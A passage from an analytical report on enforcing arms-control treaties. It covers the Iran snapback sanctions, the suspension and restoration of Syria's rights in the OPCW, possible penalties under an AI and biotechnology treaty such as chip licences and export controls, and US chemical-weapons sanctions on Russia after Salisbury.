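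The UN Security Council can impose penalties when its permanent members agree, but it acted slowly compared with the growth of the Iranian enrichment programme it was trying to stop. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at the end of 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013.

### How snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran later cheated on the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The solution was snapback, a rule under which lifted sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. The Council included the rule in Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously, according to the United Nations'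 *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

The deal had its own dispute procedure, which could take 35 days. If that failed, a party could go to the Council.

| Step under Resolution 2231 | Time limit | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A party to the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" | Before the resolution expires on 18 October 2025 | Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August |
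| A Council member submits a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted; if nobody does within ten days, the Council's president must | In time for a vote within 30 days of the notification | South Korea, that month's president, submitted the draft |
| The Council votes on the draft | Within 30 days of the notification | On 19 September the draft received 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
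| The old sanctions return unless the Council has voted to keep them lifted | At the end of the thirtieth day | The sanctions returned on 27 September |

Normally, a permanent member of the Security Council that wants to protect Iran can veto a resolution imposing sanctions. In 2025 it needed the Council to pass a resolution keeping sanctions lifted, which required nine votes and no veto. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it. A week later the Council rejected a Chinese and Russian request for six more months of relief by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

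Under snapback, governments that wanted the sanctions back could use the veto to restore them. France or Britain could have done so alone, even if the other fourteen members had voted to continue the relief.

The rule also required a party only to say that it believed Iran's failure was significant, not to prove a violation. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board had found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. This finding made the European case more persuasive, but the three governments could have acted without it. The Board did not report Iran to the Council until 9 September 2026, almost a year after the sanctions had returned. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, counts three meetings at which the Board put off the decision.

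The 30-day countdown led to some progress. On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume after the Israeli and American strikes that June. The sanctions returned anyway, and on 20 November Iran told the agency that the agreement was over, according to Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published an IAEA report in Persian. The threat of sanctions may have influenced Iran more than the sanctions themselves, but this is uncertain because Iran had just been at war and the Board had also passed another resolution against it on 20 November.

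### Sanctions that two permanent members reject

Russia and China say that the snapback never took place. At a Council meeting in March 2026, both blamed the crisis on the United States' withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018. Russia added that the three European governments had also broken the deal and so lost the right to invoke the snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. They also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that every restriction ended with it. Iran repeated this position in a letter of 2 December 2026, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

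The argument about expiry is weak on its own. Under the resolution's terms, a completed snapback cancels the expiry date, so the date matters only if the snapback was already invalid. The argument about broken promises is more serious. When the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members said it had no right to, and almost nobody treated the sanctions as restored. Britain, France and Germany never left the deal, but in October 2023 they kept some of their own sanctions that it required them to lift, saying that Iran had broken it first. The resolution did not specify whether a government that has itself breached the deal can still use the rule, and no court is assigned to decide.

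The European Union, Britain, Japan and Turkey restored restrictions within days of the September 2025 deadline. Under the old resolutions, every UN member should be applying an arms embargo, banning trade in missile technology and freezing the assets of listed people and companies. Russia and China reject that obligation, and Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran to evade the sanctions. It is unclear how well other countries are applying the sanctions, partly because the UN bodies meant to monitor them are not operating.

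A committee of all fifteen Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions, with help from a panel of experts. By September 2026 the Council had still not agreed on a chair for the committee. Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, which was due to run out nine days later.

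That resolution had 11 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The Council had split by the same count in March on whether to discuss Iran, and did so again in October, as Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports. Both meetings went ahead because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. Eleven votes were therefore enough to put Iran on the agenda, but not to keep a panel to monitor the sanctions against it. The snapback rule had prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but every later decision still followed the ordinary voting rules.

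The Board's referral in September 2026 met the same obstacle. It passed by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, and this time Russia and China voted against it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" because of their vetoes, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The voting rules were the same as in 2006, but relations among the permanent members had changed. In late October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that his inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026).

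### Vetoes and advanced capabilities

Iran had no veto and depended on friendly states that had one. But a treaty on AI and biology would have to cover the Security Council's permanent members. Companies in the United States and China build the most advanced AI models, and Britain and France have substantial AI and biotechnology industries. Russia inherited the largest biological weapons programme in history, and outsiders never confirmed that all of it had ended. Violations by these governments would be among the most dangerous, and each government could veto any Council penalty against itself.

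The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Members have rarely observed even this limited rule. In 2022 both Russia and the United States voted on Russia's complaint about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

Copying snapback would not get around this. In 2015 the Council could suspend and later restore sanctions it had imposed on Iran over several years, all with Russian and Chinese votes. It has no such sanctions for AI and biology, so it would have to agree on them in advance, and any permanent member that could imagine being the target would probably veto the resolution. Russia and China accepted an automatic penalty for Iran, but there is little reason to think that they, or the United States, would accept one for themselves.

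The parties to a treaty could instead agree to withdraw benefits that the treaty provides, such as votes, offices and technical help, without needing the Council's approval. Suppose the violator would lose benefits worth 15 units, the parties always withdraw them after a proven violation, and the chance of detection is one half. The expected penalty is then 7.5 units, compared with zero for a Council sanction that the violator can veto. This penalty might deter a government from skipping a safeguard test but would hardly deter one that badly wanted a biological weapon.

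### Reversed votes and recusal

The CWC already uses a reversed vote for a measure milder than sanctions, the challenge inspection. Any party can request this short-notice visit to a site in another member state that it suspects of a violation. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit only if at least 31 of its 41 members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

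Nobody has requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. Governments seem to worry that a visit will find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused will ask for one in return. A reversed vote makes a measure harder to block, but a government still has to be willing to start it. For the model obligations, letting the treaty's staff start the routine steps would be better. Staff could then automatically query a missed declaration, and no government would have to accuse another.

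Recusal, which bars the accused state from voting, is sensible, but under consensus rules an ally can still block action. In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a forum that normally worked by consensus, agreed that it could act without the consent of a state guilty of "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations. It used the rule that July to suspend Yugoslavia. Its successor organisation could not do the same to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Belarus would have objected. Recusal works much better with a two-thirds majority rule, because a single ally cannot then block the decision.

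### Independent panels and penalties agreed in advance

Another remedy is to have an independent technical panel, rather than governments, decide whether a state has broken a rule. Its finding would trigger the first measures without a vote. The panel should be able to agree fairly quickly on whether a ministry filed its declaration or a developer submitted its test results. It would be much less suited to deciding whether a military institute was designing a weapon, because the evidence is often secret and the finding depends on the purpose of the work.

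Governments that cannot block a finding may try to stop the appointment of the people who would make it. Russia and China did this by rejecting all eight candidates for the Iran panel. The American block on appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body had a similar effect. That body can no longer hear appeals, so a government that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

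A biological treaty could reduce this risk if panel members stayed in office until their successors took over. The parties could elect members by a two-thirds majority from a list agreed before any case arose, and any member who was a citizen of the accused state could step aside. A large country could still refuse to fund the panel or let it in, but could not shut it down just by delaying an election.

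The UN has long had an automatic penalty for unpaid dues. A member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly unless the Assembly decides that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The IAEA has almost the same rule. One of its 35 Board members could not vote on Iran in September 2026 because it was in arrears, according to diplomats quoted in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The penalty works because anyone can check the debt, the loss is mild and the state regains its vote when it pays.

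Even this rule failed against a major power. In 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote because it had refused to pay for peacekeeping operations that it considered illegal, and France was about to reach the same point. The United States insisted on the penalty. The other members feared that the Soviet Union would leave, so the General Assembly avoided nearly all votes for an entire session, and in August 1965 the United States dropped its demand. An automatic penalty needs no vote, but governments still have to be willing to apply it.

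### The case against automatic triggers

One objection is that an automatic rule repeats its mistakes. In the earlier example with 190 parties, a single check wrongly flagged about nine innocent states. If each had to answer a question, and doing so caused 1 unit of harm, the total harm would be about 9 units. If each automatically faced sanctions that caused 60 units of harm, the total would be about 564. Three independent checks would reduce the harm from sanctions to about 1.4 units, but they would take time.

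Automatic rules can also be too rigid, because their drafters set the penalty without knowing whom it will hurt. A 1994 American law required sanctions against countries that tested nuclear weapons. It did not deter India and Pakistan, which both tested in May 1998. The sanctions would have stopped the government credits that Pakistan used to buy American wheat. By mid-July Congress had exempted food, and in October it let the president waive many of the other sanctions.

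A harsh automatic penalty may make officials less willing to find a violation. The IAEA Board avoided the word "non-compliance" over Iran in 2003 and South Korea in 2004, partly because the finding would have obliged it to report them. If a panel knew that its finding would immediately cut a country off from medical supplies, its members might demand far more evidence or describe a serious breach as a technical lapse. This problem is perhaps most serious in biology, where most early evidence will be ambiguous and panel members could almost always find an innocent explanation.

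Finally, governments might refuse to join a treaty with strong automatic penalties, and it might attract only countries that had no intention of breaking it. The major powers insisted on the veto when they founded the UN in 1945, and in 2001 the United States rejected even the BWC's draft verification protocol.

These objections apply much more strongly to automatic sanctions than to automatic requests for clarification. The CWC has 193 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, even though its reversed vote could open almost any site on their territory to inspectors. A treaty on AI and biology could automatically trigger requests for clarification, publication of a panel's finding, closer inspection and perhaps a short suspension of voting rights. A mistake at this stage is fairly easy to correct, because the accused state could ask for a second review within,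 say, 30 days, and the measure would lapse if the panel reversed its finding.

Harsher measures should need a vote. The parties could withdraw supplies or technical help by a two-thirds majority, with the accused state not voting, and individual governments could decide on their own sanctions. A permanent member could still block Security Council action against itself, but it could not stop the panel from publishing its finding. Other governments could also stop supplying the laboratory concerned without the Council's permission.

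## Suspending rights and cutting off supplies

Suspending a government's treaty rights matters only if the government values them, just as cutting off a laboratory's supplies has an effect only if the laboratory cannot easily get them elsewhere. BWC members have little to lose. They attend meetings, exchange voluntary reports and get some help from a small support office in Geneva. The CWC offers its members more, and its Article XII sets out how they can lose those benefits.

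### Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is titled *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. Its first paragraph requires the conference of all members to take the necessary measures to ensure compliance, after considering the Executive Council's recommendations. The other three paragraphs set out those measures.

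Under paragraph 2, the Council first asks the state to correct the problem by a certain date. If the state fails, the Conference may restrict or suspend its "rights and privileges" until it takes the steps needed to comply. The paragraph does not list those rights. The obvious ones are voting and holding office, but members also have a right to help if someone attacks them with chemical weapons, and suspending that right would mainly endanger civilians.

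When forbidden activities may seriously damage the convention's purpose, paragraph 3 lets the Conference recommend collective measures, such as limits on chemical exports to the violator, but each government decides whether to follow them. Under paragraph 4, the Conference "shall" bring cases "of particular gravity" to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Because the Conference also judges which cases are that grave, it has more freedom than "shall" suggests.

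The OPCW cannot expel a member, as the news site Syria Direct explains. This is sensible because a state outside the convention would no longer have to admit inspectors.

The convention does not rank violations by severity, according to UNIDIR (2023), and the OPCW has handled administrative failures without invoking Article XII. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the first declarations were still missing, and the United States was late with its declaration on the chemical industry. OPCW staff offered legal and technical help and avoided the word "non-compliance". In 2003 the members gave themselves two years to pass the necessary laws, but 97 states still had not taken all the required measures in 2013. National laws improved over time, but ten years is a long time to wait for a DNA screening law. A deadline with a mild penalty might have shortened the delay.

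At least one proposal for AI already copies this procedure. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft treaty on AI, borrows from Article XII but gives a state five days to answer a request for clarification, instead of the CWC's ten. The period is shorter because digital developments spread quickly. Five days is enough to say whether a developer tested a model, but probably too short for a poor country's health ministry to find out what happened in a provincial laboratory.

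### Syria's suspension and return

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange a deal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013. The Security Council then adopted Resolution 2118, warning of sanctions or force if Syria did not comply. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries destroyed the chemicals that Syria shipped abroad, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

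The attacks continued. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, which began in 2015, found Syrian forces responsible for three attacks with toxic chemicals in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The Council did not act on its warning. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation, which ended in November.

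The attribution team that the OPCW's members approved in June 2018 issued its first report in April 2020, on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian aircraft had twice dropped bombs containing sarin, and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital. The three attacks affected at least 106 people. The findings also implied that Syria's 2013 declaration was false, since Syria must still have had sarin in 2017.

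On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council made the request that paragraph 2 requires, giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, as DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* reports. That was 85% of the votes cast, above the two-thirds needed. Syria was the first member to lose rights since the OPCW began work in 1997, according to Quinn and Masterson (2021) in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The Russian Federation (2021) called the vote "truly a black day" in the organisation's history.

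The penalty was narrow. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold any office in the organisation. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it still had to meet all its obligations, including accepting inspections. Its rights would return once the Director-General reported that it had met all three of the July 2020 demands.

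The suspension had little visible effect on the Assad government, which still did not meet the demands. *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2025), an Executive Council decision from October 2025, refers to more than 11 years of obstruction by the former regime. The last attack that OPCW investigators are known to have attributed to that government took place in April 2018, three years before the suspension. American, British and French air strikes that month and the government's victories in the war explain the lull better than the suspension does. In November 2023 the Conference also used paragraph 3, recommending by 69 votes to 10 that members restrict transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, but this did not produce an honest declaration either.

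None of this is surprising, because Syria lost one vote among 193 while Russia was protecting it in the Security Council and its government was fighting for survival. S in the deterrence condition was therefore close to zero. The decision also came four years after the attacks it punished.

After Bashar Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let the inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited more than 20 sites by May 2026. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected over 100 more. The inspectors found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels, dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Among the setbacks, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, which the Syrian army was investigating.

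Syria's new government was cooperating, but in May 2026 the OPCW reported that it had still not completed any of the three measures required to regain its rights, and 19 of 26 questions about the original declaration were open. The Conference had already changed the procedure in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" and added that this set no precedent. Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, and the Council restored its rights on 9 July. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, 67 states sponsored the decision and nobody objected. AP (2026) described it as a reward for "constructive engagement".

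This was probably the right decision. The 2021 condition suited a government that knew what it was hiding, but its successor has to search for the weapons, and a long search is not evidence of bad faith. However, another suspended state may now expect the members to relax their conditions, whatever they said about precedent. The members would have done better to set stages in 2021, for instance by returning the right to hold office when inspectors got free access, and the vote when Syria submitted a corrected declaration.

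The episode also shows that a mild suspension has some value when the government wants approval from abroad. Assad's government hardly needed the OPCW's approval, but its successor wanted to rebuild relations with the West and thanked the Netherlands for helping to restore its rights. Cooperation has continued since July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August. In November a Syrian delegation asked for a timetable for ending the remaining exceptional measures, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy*, so the members still have something to offer Syria.

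### What an AI and biotechnology regime could withhold

Suspending a state's voting rights would matter more in the BWC than in the OPCW, because the BWC decides by consensus, which lets any party block a decision. But the parties could hardly agree to a suspension, since any of them, including the state facing it, could block it.

The treaty body controls votes, offices and any assistance it pays for. Chips, cloud services and AI models mostly belong to companies, so the body could withhold them only through the governments that regulate those companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Conference of the States Parties recommend such measures. A stronger treaty could require each party to suspend exports after a two-thirds vote.

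The table sets out six benefits that an AI and biotechnology regime might use. The conditions for restoring them are illustrative.

| Benefit | Who supplies it | How fast a cut-off bites | Who else it would hurt | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the best | Slowly, since chips already in the country run for years | Universities, hospitals and the chip makers | A repeat test shows that the safeguards work, and the state accounts for its large chip clusters |
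| Cloud computing | Three American companies have over 60% of the world market; Chinese companies are the main alternative | Within hours or days | Any business that uses the same account or data centre | The forbidden project has stopped, and the provider has checked who the customer is |
| Access to frontier models | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | At once | Doctors, programmers and students | The institution explains its past use and accepts monitoring |
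| Custom DNA and synthesis equipment | Dozens of DNA suppliers in several countries; fewer companies make the machines | Days or weeks for DNA; longer for machines, which run until chemicals or parts run out | Diagnostic laboratories and vaccine makers | A screening law is in force, and suppliers pass inspections and test orders |
| Shared biological data | Large public databases that copy one another; a few sensitive collections with controlled access | At once for new data, but copies remain | Scientists tracking outbreaks, including those abroad | The state files the missing declaration or incident report, and inspectors confirm it |
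| Scientific assistance | The treaty body and donor governments | Over months, as projects stop | Patients, farmers and the state's own regulators | The state completes the first steps of its correction plan |

Concentrated supply makes a cutoff more effective only if the suppliers agree to it. When OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, Chinese competitors quickly offered discounts and help with switching, so customers still had a similar service. The measure would have hurt them much more if the Chinese companies had been part of the same arrangement.

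A cut-off also works against customers, not suppliers. The United States would not lose access to American chips or models if it violated the treaty, and China has its own models and a growing chip industry. The measures in the table would mostly affect other countries, so a treaty that relied heavily on them would look to many governments like rules for everyone except the two leading AI powers. Suspending voting rights and eligibility for office, and publishing findings, would at least apply equally to all countries.

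The IAEA's handling of Iran shows how to limit harm to bystanders. After the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, the agency's Board suspended or restricted 22 of its 55 assistance projects involving Iran. The sanctions resolution allowed help with medicine, food, agriculture and safety to continue. A biological regime could similarly stop supplies to the institute that broke the rules while hospitals kept receiving DNA for diagnostic tests. It would have to check that the institute was not ordering through a hospital, which is easier when the state admits inspectors.

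Data are harder to withhold. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from its controlled-access databases. The ban prevents new downloads but not the use of data already downloaded. Cutting a country off from information about viruses could delay its warning to other countries about an outbreak. It makes sense to restrict only the sensitive collections and leave disease monitoring alone.

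Suspending assistance needs the most care, because a state that neglected DNA screening for lack of inspectors will not improve if the treaty body stops training them. The parties could instead suspend prestigious research projects and grants for new equipment, and keep paying for the work that would bring the state into compliance.

### Chips with licences that can lapse

Withholding new chips does not stop a violator from using the chips it already has. One possible remedy is offline licensing, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes among its proposals for pausing dangerous AI training.

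In the usual design, the manufacturer gives each chip an identity, a counter and a way to check digital signatures. A licensing body signs a licence, a small file that allows that chip a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, then counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until the owner loads a new licence. The owner can carry the file into the data centre by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. To penalise a violator, the licensing body doesn't renew the licence.

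Like snapback, an expiring licence imposes a restriction if governments do nothing, whereas a new export ban requires them to act. But an unresolved dispute between governments could also stop computers that run a hospital or an electricity grid, so any real system would need a grace period and exemptions for essential services.

The technology is not ready for this. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that need hardware changes. Some of the parts exist. Advanced AI chips already check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, and some can prove their identity to another computer. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. A licence lock is harder to build because it must resist a government that has the chip, skilled engineers and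 years to work on it. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that one could. Chips made without the necessary features would also stay in use for years.

Buyers may not want such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch and argued that building one would help hackers. Governments could reduce the distrust by sharing control. If a licence needed signatures from three of five governments, at least three would have to refuse before a chip stopped. China would still have to believe that the manufacturer had left no other way to access the chip.

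A licence designed to stop the largest general models would let through Evo 2, a large biological AI model that American researchers released in 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals that put the first ceiling on training at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of that. The US government's 2023 order on AI dealt with this problem by setting a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But a chip's count of operations does not show what they are for, so a limit that low would also catch a great deal of ordinary AI work.

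### What chip export controls have shown

The best evidence on cutting off access to computing comes from American controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022. A single government imposed them, with broader aims than enforcing a treaty, but companies on both sides have had four years to adapt.

The first weakness was in the threshold. Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H800, whose slower connections to other chips kept it just inside the rules. The United States closed this gap in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many of the chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

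Smuggling came next. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain, but individual cases confirm that the trade is large. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Companies could also rent controlled chips in data centres outside China, often legally.

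Chinese chips have replaced only part of the missing supply. A senior American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while analysts think Chinese companies bought about a million H20s from Nvidia in 2024. Huawei also got some of its supply by evading the controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington institute, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor parts that reached Huawei through front companies.

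The controls on advanced chips made large-scale AI work in China slower and more expensive, but did not stop it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban rather than money.

Leakage weakens a penalty. Suppose a ban would deny a country 100 units of computing a year, but smugglers bring in 15, local factories make 25 and companies rent 20 abroad. The country then loses only 40 units. If the smuggled and rented chips come from the usual suppliers, those suppliers lose sales of 65 units, which is more than the violator loses. Their governments will then hear many complaints about the policy. Registering chips and checking buyers, which Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose, would reduce the smuggling but not the local production.

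Chip controls can slow a national AI industry, but they are a poor way to stop a single biological institute from training a model. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model, used about 2,000 advanced chips. If the middle estimate of smuggling is right, 1.4% of the chips smuggled in a single year would be enough to train a model of that size.

Offers to restore supplies have also had less appeal than expected. The United States effectively banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter as a result. The United States allowed sales again in July, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In January 2026 the United States began to consider exports of the H200, a considerably stronger chip, case by case. A country that has spent years replacing a supplier may not want to depend on it again, so the offer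 to restore supplies loses value the longer the cut-off lasts. This favours writing short suspensions into a treaty, with clear conditions for lifting them.

### Article X and the right to peaceful biology

Many developing countries would object that the BWC already promises them much of what such a regime would withhold. In Article X, the parties commit to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. A new treaty that let rich countries cut off DNA or laboratory equipment could look like a way for those countries to escape that promise.

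Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention covers only peaceful purposes, and Article III forbids the parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone or to help anyone make them. A government that knows an institute is developing a weapon must therefore refuse to help it.

That answer does not cover the more common violations. If a state files its declaration late, nobody has shown that its vaccine research isn't peaceful, and cutting off its DNA supplies would conflict with Article X in spirit and perhaps in law. States could agree to such penalties in advance by joining the new treaty. CWC members did something similar, since their convention promises peaceful exchange in Article XI and allows the suspension of rights in Article XII. But a state that joined only the BWC would not have agreed to these penalties.

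Leaving the existing promise alone and creating new benefits would be safer. The treaty could offer its members a fund for laboratory equipment, shared facilities for testing AI models, or faster export licences, and make these depend on compliance. A member that lost them would be no worse off than under the BWC. The benefits would also give poorer countries a reason to join, which matters in the current BWC talks, where access to technology has been one of the hardest subjects. The drawback is that donors have to pay for a benefit before anyone can threaten to withhold it.

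### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can recall published model weights, so a state that loses access to a company's AI service can download an open model the same day and run it on its own computers. If that model is nearly as good as the company's, losing access does the state little harm.

A regime can still withhold the many chips needed to run the largest open models at scale, as well as cloud services, technical support and newer models that companies do not publish. Losing these will matter to a state that wants to keep up in science and business, because today's open models may look weak in two years. It will matter much less to a weapons programme, because a model that can already help with a dangerous design doesn't become less dangerous as better ones appear.

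The regime can therefore reasonably withhold access to models for a missed safety test or a false report, where the aim is to deter neglect. To stop weapons work, it should concentrate on withholding what the institute cannot download: custom DNA, equipment, the chemicals its machines use and the help of foreign specialists. The parties should restore these only after inspectors have seen that the work has stopped. A correction plan or a promise would be enough to lift the milder penalties, but not these, because the first shipment could be all the institute needs.

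## Economic sanctions by governments

A government can punish a violator without a treaty body's permission, and no other country can veto its decision. It can stop its own aid, arms sales and loans, and usually restrict trade under its own laws. But when a government acts alone, the severity of the penalty depends on how much the violator needs that government's country, and on how much business that country is willing to give up.

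### The American law of 1991

The Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act, which the US Congress passed in 1991, is the closest thing to a graduated response in existing law. It provides for two rounds of sanctions with a test between them. The table is based on the text in the U.S. Code (2010).

| Stage | Timing | What the president must do |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | Within 60 days of receiving "persuasive information" | Decide whether a foreign government has used chemical or biological weapons in violation of international law, or lethal ones against its own people |
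| First round | At once | End arms sales, military financing and aid other than food and urgent relief; refuse government credit; ban exports of goods controlled for national security |
| Test | Within three months of the determination | Certify that the government has stopped, has given reliable assurances, and will admit impartial inspectors (or that other reliable checks exist) |
| Second round | If the government fails the test | Impose at least three of six measures: oppose international loans, ban bank loans to the government, ban nearly all other exports, restrict imports, downgrade diplomatic relations, or stop its state airlines from flying to the United States |
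| Ending | After at least 12 months | Lift the sanctions if the government has given assurances, is not preparing to use the weapons, accepts inspection and is compensating the victims |

Since 1993 the State Department has made most of these decisions for the president. It must weigh physical and circumstantial evidence, accounts from victims and witnesses, and whether the accused government could have obtained the weapon. It must also consider whether that government would admit a UN team, so an innocent government can help clear itself by agreeing to let one in.

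Information about preparations can start the inquiry, but only use leads to sanctions. A country could secretly build a biological arsenal without facing either round of sanctions, though other American laws might apply. This gap is serious because some biological weapons could start an epidemic the first time anyone used them.

The president can waive almost any measure by certifying that the waiver is essential to national security and giving Congress 15 days' notice. He can also waive sanctions after a fundamental change in the sanctioned government's leadership and policies. President Trump used that ground for Syria in June 2025, after Assad's fall.

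A government that denies the attack will find the sanctions hard to end, because it can hardly compensate victims without admitting what it did. In practice it has to wait for a waiver or for new leaders.

### Salisbury and its aftermath

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. British authorities identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed, and the OPCW confirmed the identification. At least 28 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia, the Skripal Poisoning, and U.S. Sanctions* (2019). Russia denied involvement.

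The sanctions took much longer than the expulsions. The United States publicly blamed Russia in April but did not make the formal determination until 6 August. The first round took effect on 27 August, with waivers for aid, space cooperation, flight safety and many sales to commercial buyers. In November the State Department told Congress that Russia had not met the conditions, so the second round was due.

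The additional US sanctions on Russia took effect on 26 August 2019, more than nine months late. The State Department's *Imposition of Additional Sanctions on Russia* (2019) lists three measures: American opposition to international loans, a ban on bank loans and an export ban. Waivers greatly weakened both bans. The ban on bank loans covered only new loans and bonds in currencies other than the rouble, and American banks could still lend to Russian state companies. The export ban nominally covered everything except food and farm products, but the waivers left most civilian trade under the existing licensing policy.

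The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright expected both rounds of US sanctions on Russia under the CBW Act to have minimal impact (*US imposes second round of CBW Act sanctions on Russia*). RFE/RL (2019) reported that Alfa Bank in Moscow called the second round "relatively lenient" and thought it might even help Russia if it headed off harsher measures in Congress.

In August 2020, a year after the second round of sanctions, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight, and German officials found that he too had been poisoned with a Novichok. The United States blamed Russian security officers and made a second determination in March 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia* (2021), the government had still not announced the next round in July, a month after the deadline. The State Department published it in September. In May 2024, the department made a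 third determination, that Russia had used the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

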